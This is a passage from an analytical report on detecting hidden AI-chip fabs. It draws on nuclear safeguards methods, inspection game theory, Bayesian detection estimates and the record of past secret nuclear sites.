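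The analysts Listner, Canty, Niemeyer, Rezniczek and Stein turned the analysis into a mathematical procedure. They start with a network in which each point is a form of nuclear material and each line is a process that turns one form into another. A process can involve diverting material from a declared facility, misusing a declared facility, importing material secretly, or running a secret plant. If a state has no enrichment plant, they delete the lines for misusing one, but they always keep the line for secret enrichment, since any state might attempt it.

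Experts then grade each process from 0 (very attractive to the state) to 3 (very unattractive) on technical difficulty, time and cost. The average of the three grades is the weight of the line for that process. A computer program finds every path from the starting point to weapons-usable material and adds up the weights along each one. The lower the total, the more attractive the path.

Two simplified paths with invented grades illustrate the method. In the first, a state diverts declared spent fuel (grades of 1, 0 and 1, which average 0.67) and extracts the plutonium in a secret plant (2, 2 and 2), for a total of 2.67. In the second, it secretly imports uranium (1, 1 and 1), converts it to a gas in a secret plant (1, 2 and 1) and enriches it in another (3, 3 and 3), for a total of 5.33. The first path is twice as attractive because its total is half as large, but the program keeps both because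 a state may prefer a harder route if nobody is watching it.

The IAEA has since built its own software for this work. *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sets a detection target for each step so that the whole path meets a coverage goal. The tool then calculates the minimum frequency and intensity of monitoring needed to meet those targets.

A similar network for chips would start with silicon wafers, machines and designs, and end with a working data centre. It would include the diversion of chips from a declared fab as well as secret production, so it could show whether a hidden fab is a state's best option. If smuggling is easier, an inspectorate should not spend most of its budget looking for fabs. The grades would be harder to justify than in the nuclear case, because states have built secret enrichment and reprocessing plants, but nobody has publicly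 documented a secret fab for advanced chips.

### Inspection as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, brings the state's choice into the calculation. Suppose a state gains b if it cheats and escapes detection, and loses c if it is caught. P is the probability of detection. Its expected payoff from cheating is

(1 − P) × b − P × c

If a state that complies gets zero, cheating is a bad bet when this expression is below zero. Rearranging gives the condition for deterrence:

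P > b / (b + c)

A state that would lose four times as much if caught as it could gain is deterred once the probability of detection, P, exceeds 20%. If it would lose only a quarter of what it could gain, P must exceed 80%. The detection probability needed for deterrence therefore depends on what the state could gain and on how severe and certain it expects punishment to be.

Listner and colleagues extend the model to include false alarms against compliant states. If a false alarm costs the state f and occurs with probability α, the expected payoff of compliance is −fα, and the condition for deterrence becomes P > (b + fα) / (b + c). With a gain b of 1, a loss c of 4, a false-alarm cost of 2 and a false-alarm probability of 30%, the required P rises from 20% to 32%. Frequent false accusations therefore weaken deterrence, because they make compliance worth less.

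The model also gives each path its own gain. The most attractive path has a gain of 1, and the gain from any other path is the shortest total divided by that path's total, so the uranium path in the example has a gain of 0.5. The chance of escaping detection on a path is the product of the chances of escaping at each step. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of detecting the diversion of spent fuel, a 30% chance of detecting a secret reprocessing plant and a 20% chance of detecting each step of the uranium path, and that the state would lose 0.4 if caught.

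| Path | Gain if undetected | Detection probability | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert spent fuel, extract plutonium secretly | 1.0 | 93% | 71% |
| Import, convert and enrich uranium secretly | 0.5 | 49% | 56% |

The state is deterred from the more attractive path, which uses spent fuel, but is still tempted by the uranium path. Extra inspections of the spent fuel would therefore achieve nothing. If inspectors instead doubled the chance of detecting one of the uranium steps to 40%, the detection probability for that path would rise to 62%, and the state would be deterred from both. This is the strongest argument for estimating the chance of detecting secret plants, even if the estimate is poor, because an agency that left them out of the calculation would keep improving its coverage of a path the state was already deterred from taking.

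Inspectors and the state each respond to what the other does, so Listner and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. These strategies can be random. Suppose two paths are equally attractive to the state, and inspectors have the resources to reach a 90% detection probability on only one. If they always choose the same path, the state will take the other, but if they choose between them with equal probability and keep the choice secret, each path has a 45% detection probability. This deters a state that would lose at least about 1.2 times as much if caught as it would gain if undetected.

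The model's result is an effectiveness score, from 0%, where the state cheats with no possibility of detection, to 100%, where it almost certainly complies and there are no false alarms. Repeating the calculation for different budgets shows the cheapest way to reach a given score. Listner, Niemeyer and colleagues later published the game in an operations research journal as *A strategic model for state compliance verification* (2016). *Acquisition Path Analysis Modeling Using the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (Stein, Rezniczek and colleagues, 2016) applies the approach to the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

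The deterrence condition applies to any violation, including a hidden fab. A state is punished only if other governments are sure enough to act, so P has to be the probability of confirmation, which can be much lower than the probability of suspicion. Deterrence also depends on the state's own estimate of P, which may be far from the inspectors'.

The remaining difference is that a fab delivers its benefits gradually. A state caught after two years of production may keep the chips it has made, or the AI systems it has trained with them. If it keeps a fraction g of the gain even when caught, the condition becomes P > b / ((1 − g) × b + c). If the loss c equals the gain b, deterrence requires P above 50% when the state keeps nothing, and above 67% when it keeps half. If the loss is only 0.4 of the gain and the state keeps half, the threshold exceeds 1, so even certain detection would not deter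 it. Detecting a fab early can therefore matter more than having a high probability of detecting it.

The results are only as reliable as the assumed payoffs, and nobody can observe what a government would gain from a bomb or an AI advantage. Listner and colleagues acknowledge that the analyst must choose many parameters, which affect the outcome in very complex ways.

### Estimating the missing probability

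The game requires a probability of detecting secret plants, and Listner and colleagues propose four ways to estimate it. The simplest is to copy the figure for declared facilities. If inspectors who use every available measure have a 90% chance of detecting a violation at a declared site, the analyst assumes that they also have a 90% chance of finding a secret plant when they use every measure available for finding one. If they use half of those measures, the estimate falls to 45%. Listner and colleagues say these numbers are almost impossible to validate. There is little reason to expect the two probabilities to be similar, since the agency chose the 90% level for sampling from a known list.

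Analysts can also use history to estimate the probability that a violation escapes detection, by dividing the number of violations that did so by the total number. Listner and colleagues warn that there are few cases. A more serious problem is that the count of undetected violations includes only programmes that came to light long afterwards. Programmes that are still secret are missing from the data, so the method will tend to overstate the probability of detection.

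A more promising method divides inspectors' work into planning, collecting, processing, analysing and passing on information. A secret plant goes undetected if any of these five stages fails. If each stage has an independent 10% chance of failure, inspectors miss 41% of plants (1 − 0.9⁵). The method shows where improvement would help most, but it requires an estimate of the error rate at each stage. These rates would be easier to estimate for fabs than for nuclear plants, because an inspectorate could test its analysts on hundreds of declared fabs. The method applies the same formula to false alarms, which is less convincing because a good analyst may correct a mistake made during collection.

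The remaining proposal uses Bayes' rule. The IAEA's "physical model" of the nuclear fuel cycle lists the signs that each activity could produce. Analysts estimate how probable each sign is with and without a secret plant. They then calculate the probability of a plant for every possible combination of signs and raise an alarm when that probability passes a threshold.

This example uses invented probabilities for two independent signs of a secret plant. A suspicious purchase occurs in 60% of cases with a plant and 10% without one. A suspicious trace in an environmental sample occurs in 40% of cases with a plant and 5% without one. Analysts raise the alarm when they estimate at least a 50% probability of a plant. If they start from 10%, either sign alone raises their estimate to just under 30%, and both together raise it to 84%. They therefore raise the alarm only if both signs appear, which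 gives them a 24% detection rate and a 0.5% false-alarm rate. If they start from 25%, either sign alone is enough to raise the alarm, so they detect 76% of plants, but their false-alarm rate rises to 14.5%.

The evidence is equally good in both cases, but the detection probability has tripled because of the starting assumption. This is a problem for an international agency, which is supposed to treat states alike. Listner and colleagues say that it would have to assume the same starting probability for every state, although this hardly reflects reality. A chip inspectorate would face the same choice. It could avoid part of the problem by basing its alarm rule on the evidence alone, for example a likelihood ratio above 10, and letting governments apply their own starting probabilities.

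### Bayesian networks

Analysts can use a Bayesian network to combine dozens of signs that depend on each other. The network is a diagram in which each node is an uncertain fact and each arrow shows that one fact affects the probability of another. A network for a nuclear programme might have a state's motives and technical ability at the top, activities such as importing, converting and enriching uranium in the middle, and observable signs such as a purchase of special steel or a new power line at the bottom. Each node has a table that gives its probability for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it. When an analyst enters an observation, software updates the probabilities of the other nodes.

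The network's main advantage over multiplying separate probabilities is that it can include shared causes. In the earlier example of careless and secretive states, a signal from one channel makes it 92% likely that the fab's owner is careless, and raises the chance of a signal from any other channel from 30% to 51%. The network adjusts for this automatically. If the other channels then show nothing, it counts that as stronger evidence that the first signal was a false alarm.

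The network's probability tables are its weak point. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents needs 32 probabilities. Engineering knowledge can supply some of them, since a plant of a given size needs a known amount of equipment, but experts have to estimate most of those that concern motives and secrecy. Analysts can test the network by entering the evidence on a past programme in the order it became available and checking when the network would have indicated a covert programme. However, there are few past programmes, and the people who build the network already know how each one ended. If the same cases were used to set the probabilities, good results show only that the network can reproduce those cases.

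For fabs, the estimates at the bottom of the network would have better evidence behind them than those at the top. Analysts could use data from declared fabs to estimate how often construction of a given size comes with particular deliveries, power connections and job advertisements. They would have no comparable record of how often a state chooses to build a secret fab, or how its secrecy affects these signs.

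### Searching for traces in the air

Some nuclear activities release substances that few other activities produce, so analysts can use physics to calculate how far away a detector could pick them up. The clearest case is the monitoring of nuclear test explosions. Baker describes a network of about 300 sensor stations that register the waves and airborne particles from a blast, and Allison and Herzog note that its operators aim to detect a one-kiloton explosion with a probability of at least 90%. The network's designers can estimate this probability for a secret test at an unknown location because they can model the waves from an explosion anywhere.

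Reprocessing is the next best case. To extract plutonium, a plant cuts up and dissolves spent fuel, which releases the radioactive gas krypton-85. Krypton barely reacts with other substances, so ordinary filters do not stop it. Based on standard nuclear data, the fuel needed for 8 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium contains roughly 100 trillion becquerels of krypton-85, where one becquerel is one radioactive decay per second.

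As a rough calculation, suppose the plant releases the gas over a month, and that 100 kilometres downwind the plume is 20 kilometres wide and 1 kilometre deep in a wind of 5 metres per second. The release then mixes with 100 million cubic metres of air every second, which adds about 0.4 becquerels to each cubic metre. Air in the northern hemisphere already contains about 1.5 becquerels per cubic metre, mainly because of commercial reprocessing, so a detector inside the plume would register an increase of about a quarter. At ten times the distance, with a plume ten times as wide, the increase would be under 3% and could easily be mistaken for normal variation. The plume's dimensions are assumptions, and real plumes are much less regular.

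The detector also has to be in the plume. A plume 20 kilometres wide covers about 3% of the circumference of a circle with a radius of 100 kilometres, so if all wind directions are equally likely, a single station at that distance has a 3% chance of being downwind on a given day. Over a 30-day release, its chance of collecting at least one useful sample is about 62% if each day is independent, but the chance is lower in practice because the wind often blows from the same direction for days. A country of a million square kilometres would need about 40 stations to have every point within 100 kilometres of one.

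In wide-area environmental sampling, inspectors collect air, water or soil across a region without suspecting any particular site. Allison and Herzog list it among the emerging techniques that the IAEA could still adopt. Its detection probability depends on the number of stations, the weather, the background level and the size of the release. Unlike the factors for most other channels, all of these can be measured or modelled.

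Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, are much harder to find this way. The gas inside the machines is below atmospheric pressure, so a leak mostly draws air in instead of letting uranium out. The plants use roughly a fiftieth of the electricity that the older gaseous diffusion method needs for the same amount of enrichment, and they can fit into an ordinary industrial building. Converting the uranium into a gas beforehand can release more of it, and the escaped gas reacts with moisture in the air to form tiny particles that contain uranium. But soil and dust contain natural uranium, so a small increase is weak evidence unless the laboratory can also tell that the particles have an unusual chemical form.

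A plutonium programme also gives watchers more than one chance to detect it. The state must run a reactor before it can reprocess anything, and the reactor produces a lot of heat that satellites may detect. The state must then move and handle fuel so radioactive that the work requires thick shielding. A centrifuge programme has no equivalent to the reactor. Its most exposed steps may be buying parts and obtaining uranium, so the probability of detecting it depends more on procurement and human sources.

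Like reprocessing plants, which release krypton, fabs can release distinctive gases, in their case fluorine-based ones. However, treatment equipment can destroy much of these gases before they leave the building, and other electronics factories use them too. Analysts can use the same calculation for a fab if they know how much gas it releases, how much the wind dilutes it and how much is already in the air. The krypton result does not apply to fabs, because it depends on krypton being hard to capture and having few other sources.

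### Concealment technology against detection technology

All these methods assume today's technology. Allison and Herzog model how the detection probability could change over ten years as states get better tools for hiding nuclear programmes and inspectors get better tools for finding them. They represent each side's capability with an index, and chose starting values of 20 for concealment and 50 for detection to reflect a view that detection currently has the advantage. The gap, defined as concealment minus detection, therefore starts at −30.

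Concealment improves smoothly towards a ceiling of 120. Its early growth would double it every 36 months in a "limited AI" scenario, every 25 months in a "disruptive AI" scenario and every 7 months in a "transformative AI" scenario. Detection improves in jumps, because governments tend to invest after a crisis. In the standard case it gains 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. In a "moonshot" case, with large early investment, it gains 12, 10 and 10 points in years 1, 3 and 6. The chance of detecting a programme is

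0.10 + 0.90 / (1 + e^(0.4 × gap))

The article gives this formula with different signs in different places, but only this version makes detection harder as concealment improves. The 0.4 becomes 0.6 in the moonshot case, to represent better use of combined data. In the model, states attempt secret programmes at a rate of 0.05 a year. In some runs, this rate rises up to fourfold once concealment is well ahead of detection, to reflect the assumption that states will take the opportunity.

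The table shows the probability of at least one undetected attempt within ten years.

| Growth of concealment technology | Standard detection | Moonshot detection | Standard, with opportunism | Moonshot, with opportunism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | 0.3% | 16% | 0.3% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The authors conclude that early investment in detection can contain moderate growth in concealment, but not the fastest growth. For the fastest growth, they favour limits on the technology itself and efforts to reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb. They also find that, when concealment is improving quickly, making a detection upgrade two years earlier reduces risk more than doubling the upgrade's size.

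The formula explains most of these results. The chance of detection is 98% when detection leads by 10 points, 55% when the two are level, and 12% when concealment leads by 10. Detection is close to certain until the two curves nearly meet, and then quickly becomes unlikely, so each scenario's result depends mainly on when they cross. In the limited AI scenario with standard detection, this happens after about 6.3 years. With moonshot detection, the curves do not cross within the decade, but the model's equations put the crossing at about 10.3 years, because concealment continues to grow towards 120 while detection stops at 82. The near-zero risk in the moonshot case is therefore partly a result of ending the simulation at year ten.

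The starting point is also hard to defend. Allison and Herzog say they chose the slope of 0.4 to match the IAEA's 90% goal, but that goal concerns declared material, and they apply it to undeclared enrichment. Listner and colleagues described this analogy as nearly impossible to validate. The formula doesn't reproduce the 90% either, because at the starting gap of −30 it gives a detection probability above 99.99%. Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to structure thinking, not as a forecast, and its percentages should not be read as estimates of real risk.

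For fabs, the structure of the article's model is more useful than its particular growth rates. A detection rate measured today may not hold for the length of a treaty, and a small shift in relative capability could change it greatly. Much of the article's concern is that AI could replace scarce experts and that 3D printing could make parts without conspicuous factories. AI may help a state run a fab with fewer specialists, but the state would still need lithography machines, for which software is a poor substitute.

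The model also links the probability of detecting a hidden fab, P, to the probability that one exists. If better concealment tempts more states to cheat, hidden fabs become more likely as P falls. A government that learns its monitoring has weakened should then both lower P and raise its initial estimate that a hidden fab exists.

Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret programme, which gives 0.05 attempts a year. As a check, they count four secret nuclear efforts uncovered between 1991 and 2024. Excluding programmes that began before 1991 leaves two, or about 0.06 a year. The match offers limited reassurance because the count includes only discovered programmes. If half of all attempts had escaped detection, the true rate would be twice as high.

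## What past secret nuclear sites show about detection rates

Enough secret nuclear sites have been discovered since 1991 to allow a rough measurement of how long they stay hidden. The table lists six cases, with the dates when each site was suspected, located and confirmed. Most of the dates are commonly reported estimates rounded to a year, and the last column gives the shortest and longest intervals consistent with them.

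| Case | Start of work | First suspicion | Location | Confirmation | Channel of the first tip | Years from start to confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment plant at Tarmiya | 1982 (programme) or about 1987 (site) | Late 1980s | 1991 | 1991 | Purchases abroad, then a defector | 4–9 |
| Iran, Natanz | 2000 or 2001 | 2002 or earlier | 2002 | 2003 | Disputed: dissident group or US intelligence | 2–3 |
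| Iran, Fordow | Disputed: 2002, 2006 or 2007 | Some years before 2009 | Some years before 2009 | 2009 | Western intelligence, sources secret | 2–7 |
| Syria, reactor at Al Kibar | 2001 | About 2005 | 2005 or 2006 | 2007 (US and Israel), 2011 (IAEA) | Intelligence on dealings with North Korea | 6 |
| Libya, centrifuge programme | 1995 (decision) or 1997 (first machines) | About 2000 | 2003 | 2003 | Informants and intercepts in the supply network | 6–8 |
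| North Korea, enrichment | Late 1990s (programme) or 2009 (hall at Yongbyon) | 2002 or earlier | 2010 | 2010 | Purchases and dealings with Pakistan | 1–12 |

Iraq's plant used calutrons, machines that separate uranium isotopes with large magnets. The United States had stopped using this method to make bomb material soon after the Second World War, and foreign analysts were mainly watching for centrifuges. Baker writes that the programme was discovered only because a US-led coalition defeated Iraq in 1991, which gave inspectors far greater powers than usual. Without the war, the interval in the table might have been much longer.

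Natanz was arguably not undeclared in the strict sense. Under the rule Iran then followed, a state did not have to report a plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived, and Iran had not yet brought any in when a dissident group publicly identified the site in 2002.

Fordow, an enrichment plant under a mountain near Qom, has the most disputed start date. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports Iran's account that construction began in the second half of 2007, but also cites commercial satellite images that show building work from 2002 to 2004 and again from 2006. The image of 10 June 2006 in the Institute for Science and International Security's *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date* shows no sign of renewed work, so any restart that year probably came later. In 2018 Israel seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents.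 FDD (2019), a Washington think tank that takes a hard line on Iran, concluded from them that construction began as early as 2002 and that the plant was meant to make weapons-grade uranium.

Nearly a decade after the site became public, the archive moved Fordow's estimated start date back by up to five years. If similar records emerge for the other sites, they will probably move those start dates back too, because outsiders are most likely to miss the earliest work. Each change would lower the estimated detection rate.

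### Who gave the first tip

Satellite images are not known to have provided the first tip in any of the six cases. At Al Kibar, analysts found the building after other intelligence had pointed to the region. Satellites had photographed Fordow years before its exposure, but analysts had no reason to single it out. Brannan (2009), in *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran*, judged that it was originally a military tunnel site, one of many in the country.

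By Baker's count, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have investigated what proved to be undeclared nuclear facilities in four states. They depended on tips from intelligence agencies in Syria, North Korea and Iran, and had special post-war powers in Iraq. Iran wrote to the agency about its Fordow plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the United States, Britain and France revealed it, but reportedly only after learning that Western intelligence had found it.

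### A rate from six cases

The simplest estimate of the detection rate is the number of confirmations divided by the total number of years the sites were open to discovery. The shortest intervals in the table add up to 21 site-years and the longest to 45, with a midpoint of 33.

| Total site-years | Detection rate per year | Probability of confirmation within five years | 95% interval for that probability |
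|---|---|---|---|
| 21 (latest start dates) | 0.29 | 76% | 41–94% |
| 33 (midpoint) | 0.18 | 60% | 28–83% |
| 45 (earliest start dates) | 0.13 | 49% | 22–73% |

The intervals assume that the detection rate λ is constant and the sites are independent. In that case, 2λ times the total site-years follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom per detection, 12 in total. The 95% confidence interval for λ therefore runs from 4.40 to 23.34, each divided by twice the total site-years. The disputed start dates alone move the central estimate from 49% to 76%. With sampling error included, the data are compatible with values from 22% to 94%.

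The cases aren't independent either. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, so four of the six cases share a supplier. Intelligence about his network exposed Libya's program. If the six cases contain only as much information as three independent ones, the interval around the 60% estimate widens from 28–83% to 17–89%.

A constant detection rate also fits the cases poorly. With the earliest start dates, only one of the six sites, Natanz, was confirmed within five years (17%), while the formula gives 49%. With the latest dates, four of the six were confirmed within five years (67%), while the formula gives 76%. Detection seems to be rare in the first year or two and to become more likely as more people learn of the site and more equipment arrives. A five-year probability calculated from the average rate is therefore probably somewhat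 too high.

North Korea's entry may not be a detection, because its officials showed the Yongbyon centrifuge hall to visiting American scientists in November 2010. Counting it as twelve years or one year without a detection, instead of as a confirmation, leaves five detections in 33 site-years and a five-year probability of detection of 53%.

The record is more encouraging when measured by whether confirmation came before production. It did in four of the six cases (67%, with a 95% interval of 22–96%), which were Natanz, Fordow, Al Kibar and Libya. At Fordow, IAEA inspectors found pipes and mounting pads in October 2009 but no centrifuges. In the other two cases, Iraq had already enriched small amounts of uranium, and North Korea said that its hall was operating. For a fab, this measure may matter more than the number of years, since a state gains nothing from a fab until it makes chips.

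### Sites that nobody found

All these estimates leave out any site that is still secret, which makes the detection rate look too high. The next table shows how the midpoint estimate changes if we add hypothetical sites that have each stayed hidden for 15 years.

| Sites still hidden | Detection rate per year | Probability of confirmation within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 60% |
| 1 | 0.13 | 46% |
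| 3 | 0.08 | 32% |
| 6 | 0.05 | 22% |

If there were as many undiscovered sites as discovered ones, the five-year probability of detection would fall by almost two-thirds. At a rate of 0.18 a year, only about 7% of sites would stay hidden for 15 years, but this doesn't show that so many undiscovered sites are unlikely, because the rate comes only from discovered sites. If some states are much better at secrecy than others, their sites are the ones missing from the table, and the true rate would be lower.

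At least one secret plant escaped detection until its owner announced it. Argentina began building a uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu in the late 1970s and revealed it in November 1983, to the surprise of US intelligence. Argentina had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and had no duty to report the plant, but other countries still had strong reason to look for it. Adding this site's five undetected years lowers the estimate from 60% to 55%. Kangson, near Pyongyang, may have escaped detection for longer. Analysts publicly named it in 2018 as a suspected enrichment plant dating from the early 2000s, and no inspector has visited it.

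Baker gives two reasons to expect few undiscovered nuclear programmes. States want bombs largely for deterrence and prestige, which encourages those that succeed to say so, and new leaders sometimes reveal what their predecessors hid. Neither reason gives much assurance about fabs. A state can benefit from AI chips without disclosing them, and announcing a secret fab would invite other governments to shut it down. A hidden fab could therefore stay secret for longer than a hidden weapons programme.

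The public record can also understate the detection rate. Governments sometimes stop a secret project through private pressure, and if they do so early enough, the public may never hear of it. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say how many such cases there have been.

### Alarms that proved false

In August 1998 the *New York Times* reported that US spy satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain in North Korea, and that analysts believed the country planned to build a reactor and a reprocessing plant there. The Nautilus Institute, a security research group, complained that the press kept repeating the story even though the US Defense Department had denied its accuracy. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the suspicions were based on the volume of excavated soil and on dams and a pipeline that could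 have cooled a reactor.

North Korea first asked for $300 million to allow a visit to Kumchang-ri and later accepted food aid. A US team of 14 entered the site in May 1999. Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999) reports that they found a large, empty and unfinished tunnel complex. The State Department added that construction had not reached the stage at which relevant equipment would be expected, so its absence was weak evidence about the site's purpose. The shape of the tunnels was better evidence. The final US report, as summarised by the Federation of American Scientists, found them unsuitable for a plutonium-producing reactor. *State Department Release on Visit to North Korean Facility* (2000) reports that a second visit in May 2000 found nothing changed.

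Kumchang-ri and Fordow looked much alike from above. Both were tunnels that hostile states were digging into mountains, but only Fordow was a nuclear plant. Images of digging therefore have a likelihood ratio not far above 1 in countries that build many military tunnels, and analysts need another kind of evidence to tell the cases apart. The nine months between the press report on Kumchang-ri and the visit there would have given North Korea time to remove anything incriminating. A treaty on chips would need much faster access to suspected sites, although fab machinery is harder to move than papers or samples.

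The error over Iraq did more harm. In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, partly because it had bought aluminium tubes that some analysts thought were for centrifuges. Experts at the US Department of Energy disagreed, and the tubes turned out to be for rockets. By March 2003 IAEA inspectors had found no evidence of a revived programme, but governments did not act on their findings. US investigators who searched the country after the invasion found no evidence either.

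Bollfrass's journal article *Separating isotope facts from fallacies* notes that Iraq encouraged the mistake by being deliberately vague about its weapons to deter Iran. A state might similarly hint at a hidden fab to look stronger in AI than it is.

With six real sites and two prominent false alarms, about 75% of alarms were real. That share is almost certainly too high, because agencies rarely publish the suspicions they investigated and dropped. *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* notes that the US intelligence community does not systematically check its estimates against what happened, so people judge its whole record by famous failures such as Iraq.

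### Do intelligence agencies exaggerate?

Attempts to measure the whole record have reached opposite results. Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, in *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states thought to have tried to develop nuclear weapons. They found that the United States overestimated programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. They blamed mainly the influence of policy, and to a lesser extent culture and organisation. Koch's *Weapons grade* reports Montgomery's count as nine overestimates in 16 cases, among them Libya, North Korea and Iran.

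Alex Bollfrass, writing for Good Authority, found that British and US estimates during the Cold War were correct well over 90% of the time. Among the errors since the 1960s, underestimates were ten times as common as overestimates. He treats Iraq in 2003 as a major exception.

The two results may differ because the researchers counted different things. A country that was the subject of 20 accurate estimates and one serious exaggeration could count as one overestimated case in the first study and as 20 successes in the second. Montgomery's cases run from Germany in the 1940s to Iraq in the 1990s, while Bollfrass compared agencies' Cold War reports. Later evidence can also change the scores. In 2010 Montgomery doubted US claims that North Korea had a substantial enrichment programme, but later that year North Korea showed the American visitors its centrifuge hall.

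For a fab search, Montgomery and Mount's explanation matters more than their count. If a government wants to believe that a rival is cheating, its analysts may interpret evidence from every channel as a sign of cheating, and five signals that seem independent will then share the same error.

Intelligence assessments seem to improve with practice. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, studied close to 200 US assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of those he could test were correct. Accuracy was very poor in the late 1950s but high in the 1960s, and he attributes the change to learning from early failures. Analysts looking for secret fabs would start with little such experience, so their early error rates may resemble those of the late 1950s.

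### How much a clean record proves

Baker reviews the systems that verify nuclear treaties and finds that the strongest system of each type has no known major failure. For the Non-Proliferation Treaty, that system is a standard safeguards agreement combined with an Additional Protocol. Under the standard agreement alone, the IAEA missed secret nuclear facilities in Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, as well as weapons-related research in Yugoslavia and purchases by South Korea.

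Baker calls the stronger system nearly untested against secret weapons development and knows of no state that tried to build or run a secret fuel plant under it. The closest case is Iran, where inspectors used the protocol to sample three suspected sites and found particles of man-made uranium at all of them. At least some of those visits followed tips from other states, and the delay between the activity and its discovery is unknown.

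One detection in one attempt is weak evidence of a high detection rate. A system that caught only 5% of violations would produce that record 5% of the time, so the usual 95% confidence standard cannot rule out a detection probability as low as 5%. The network that listens for nuclear explosions has detected all six of North Korea's known tests, which by the same standard rules out only detection probabilities below about 61%. Ruling out those below 90% would take 29 detections without a miss.

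Baker suggests that the lack of violations is some evidence of reliable detection, at least for US-Russian arms treaties, since states may have believed they would be caught. Another explanation is that states planning to cheat avoid the strongest agreements. Bollfrass's article describes this screening effect, in which analysts learn which states to watch from their refusal to accept limits. A chip agreement would probably have the same effect, so a state's refusal to sign would be useful evidence, and a signatory's good behaviour would be weaker evidence that detection works.

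A detection system can also avoid a major failure and still be slow. Russia's violation of a treaty banning intermediate-range missiles counts as a detected case, but the United States did not accuse Russia until about five years after development began. Baker considers this adequate because the missile was still in testing and Russia had gained no great advantage. The same delay would give a hidden fab about two years of production.

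According to Baker, experts believe the early nuclear verification system was weak because its negotiators expected intelligence agencies to find secret plants and thought most states could not build a full nuclear fuel cycle alone. Anyone drafting a chip agreement risks repeating this weakness, because similar judgements now support the view that covert fabs are too difficult to build. Those judgements may be right today, as the nuclear ones were for a time, but the nuclear system took decades to change after its assumptions stopped being true.

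### From enrichment plants to fabs

A secret fab should be easier to find than a secret nuclear site in some ways. Fordow had room for about 3,000 centrifuges inside a mountain, while a modern fab is one of the largest industrial projects a country can undertake. A fab also needs a steady supply of specialised parts and chemicals after it opens. A chip programme has to produce for years to matter, whereas Iraq needed only enough uranium for a few bombs.

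Other differences make a fab harder to detect than a nuclear site. An undeclared enrichment plant has few innocent explanations, but a fab resembles many legal factories. A fab also leaves no trace as conclusive as the uranium particles found in Iran. The states in the six historical cases were already under suspicion, and most relied on foreign suppliers that intelligence agencies could penetrate. A state able to make advanced chips would have far more industry in which to hide a fab, and probably better counter-intelligence.

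Bollfrass found that intelligence assessments were less accurate for larger and more complex nuclear programmes, and for those that relied heavily on imports. He measured how well agencies understood programmes, not how often they found sites, but his results are a reason not to assume that size and foreign purchases will always expose a fab. He also found that intelligence was better where IAEA inspections of declared facilities were stricter, so inspecting declared fabs might help with the search for hidden ones.

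Nobody has data on how these differences balance out. If a fab were twice as easy to find as the nuclear sites, the midpoint rate of 0.18 would become 0.36 and the five-year probability of detection would be 84%. If it were half as easy, the rate would be 0.09 and the probability 37%. Both multipliers are assumptions, and the rate comes from six nuclear cases, so these figures are only a starting point, and evidence about fabs should be able to change them.

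## Imagery, power, water and emissions as detection channels

The six nuclear cases give a rough starting rate for finding hidden sites, but they don't cover fabs. Chip makers publish what their plants consume and release, so we can estimate the size of the physical trace that the large 7 nm example fab would leave. It is harder to estimate the chance that a watcher would recognise that trace. The detection rates below are yearly chances that a watcher identifies the right site as a probable undeclared fab. This counts as locating the fab, not confirming it.

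The example fab is large for a secret fab but small for a commercial one. It would start 240,000 wafers a year. *Enabling climate aware process development for IC chip manufacturing* (Gallagher, 2025), a presentation from the Belgian chip research centre imec, treats a plant that processes about a million wafers a year as small.

### Seeing the building

Suppose the main building is 200 metres square. In a satellite image with 3-metre pixels, its roof would cover about 4,400 pixels. Wasil and colleagues note that commercial satellites can now resolve details smaller than a metre. With half-metre pixels, the roof would cover 160,000.

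Satellites also pass over often enough. Good Authority reports that Planet operates more than 200 satellites and claims to photograph all the world's land every day. The Air & Space Forces Association talk *What Satellite Imagery Can Tell Us About China's Military Build Up* describes commercial satellites returning to some targets several times a day. Some companies also sell radar images, which clouds do not block. Even if clouds spoiled nine out of ten daily pictures, three years of construction would still produce about 110 usable ones. The probability that somebody photographs the site is therefore close to 1, which is the best-supported number in the calculation.

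Recognising the building as a fab is much less certain. During construction, analysts would see a deep excavation, heavy foundations that protect the machines from vibration, and then a bulky building with few windows. A working fab has cooling towers, rooftop exhaust equipment, gas tanks, a substation, and plants that purify water and treat waste. Many other factories have most of these features. Scher and Thiergart warn that satellite pictures may not separate even data centres from other industrial buildings.

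A plant that makes no wafers can still have the same kinds of outbuildings as a fab. The Alliance for Water Stewardship's *AWS 000412 TSMC Advanced Fab 3 Taoyuan Certification Report 1* (2025) covers a TSMC site that packages chips, where auditors inspected a wastewater plant, a water purification system, a chemical warehouse and a hazardous-waste store.

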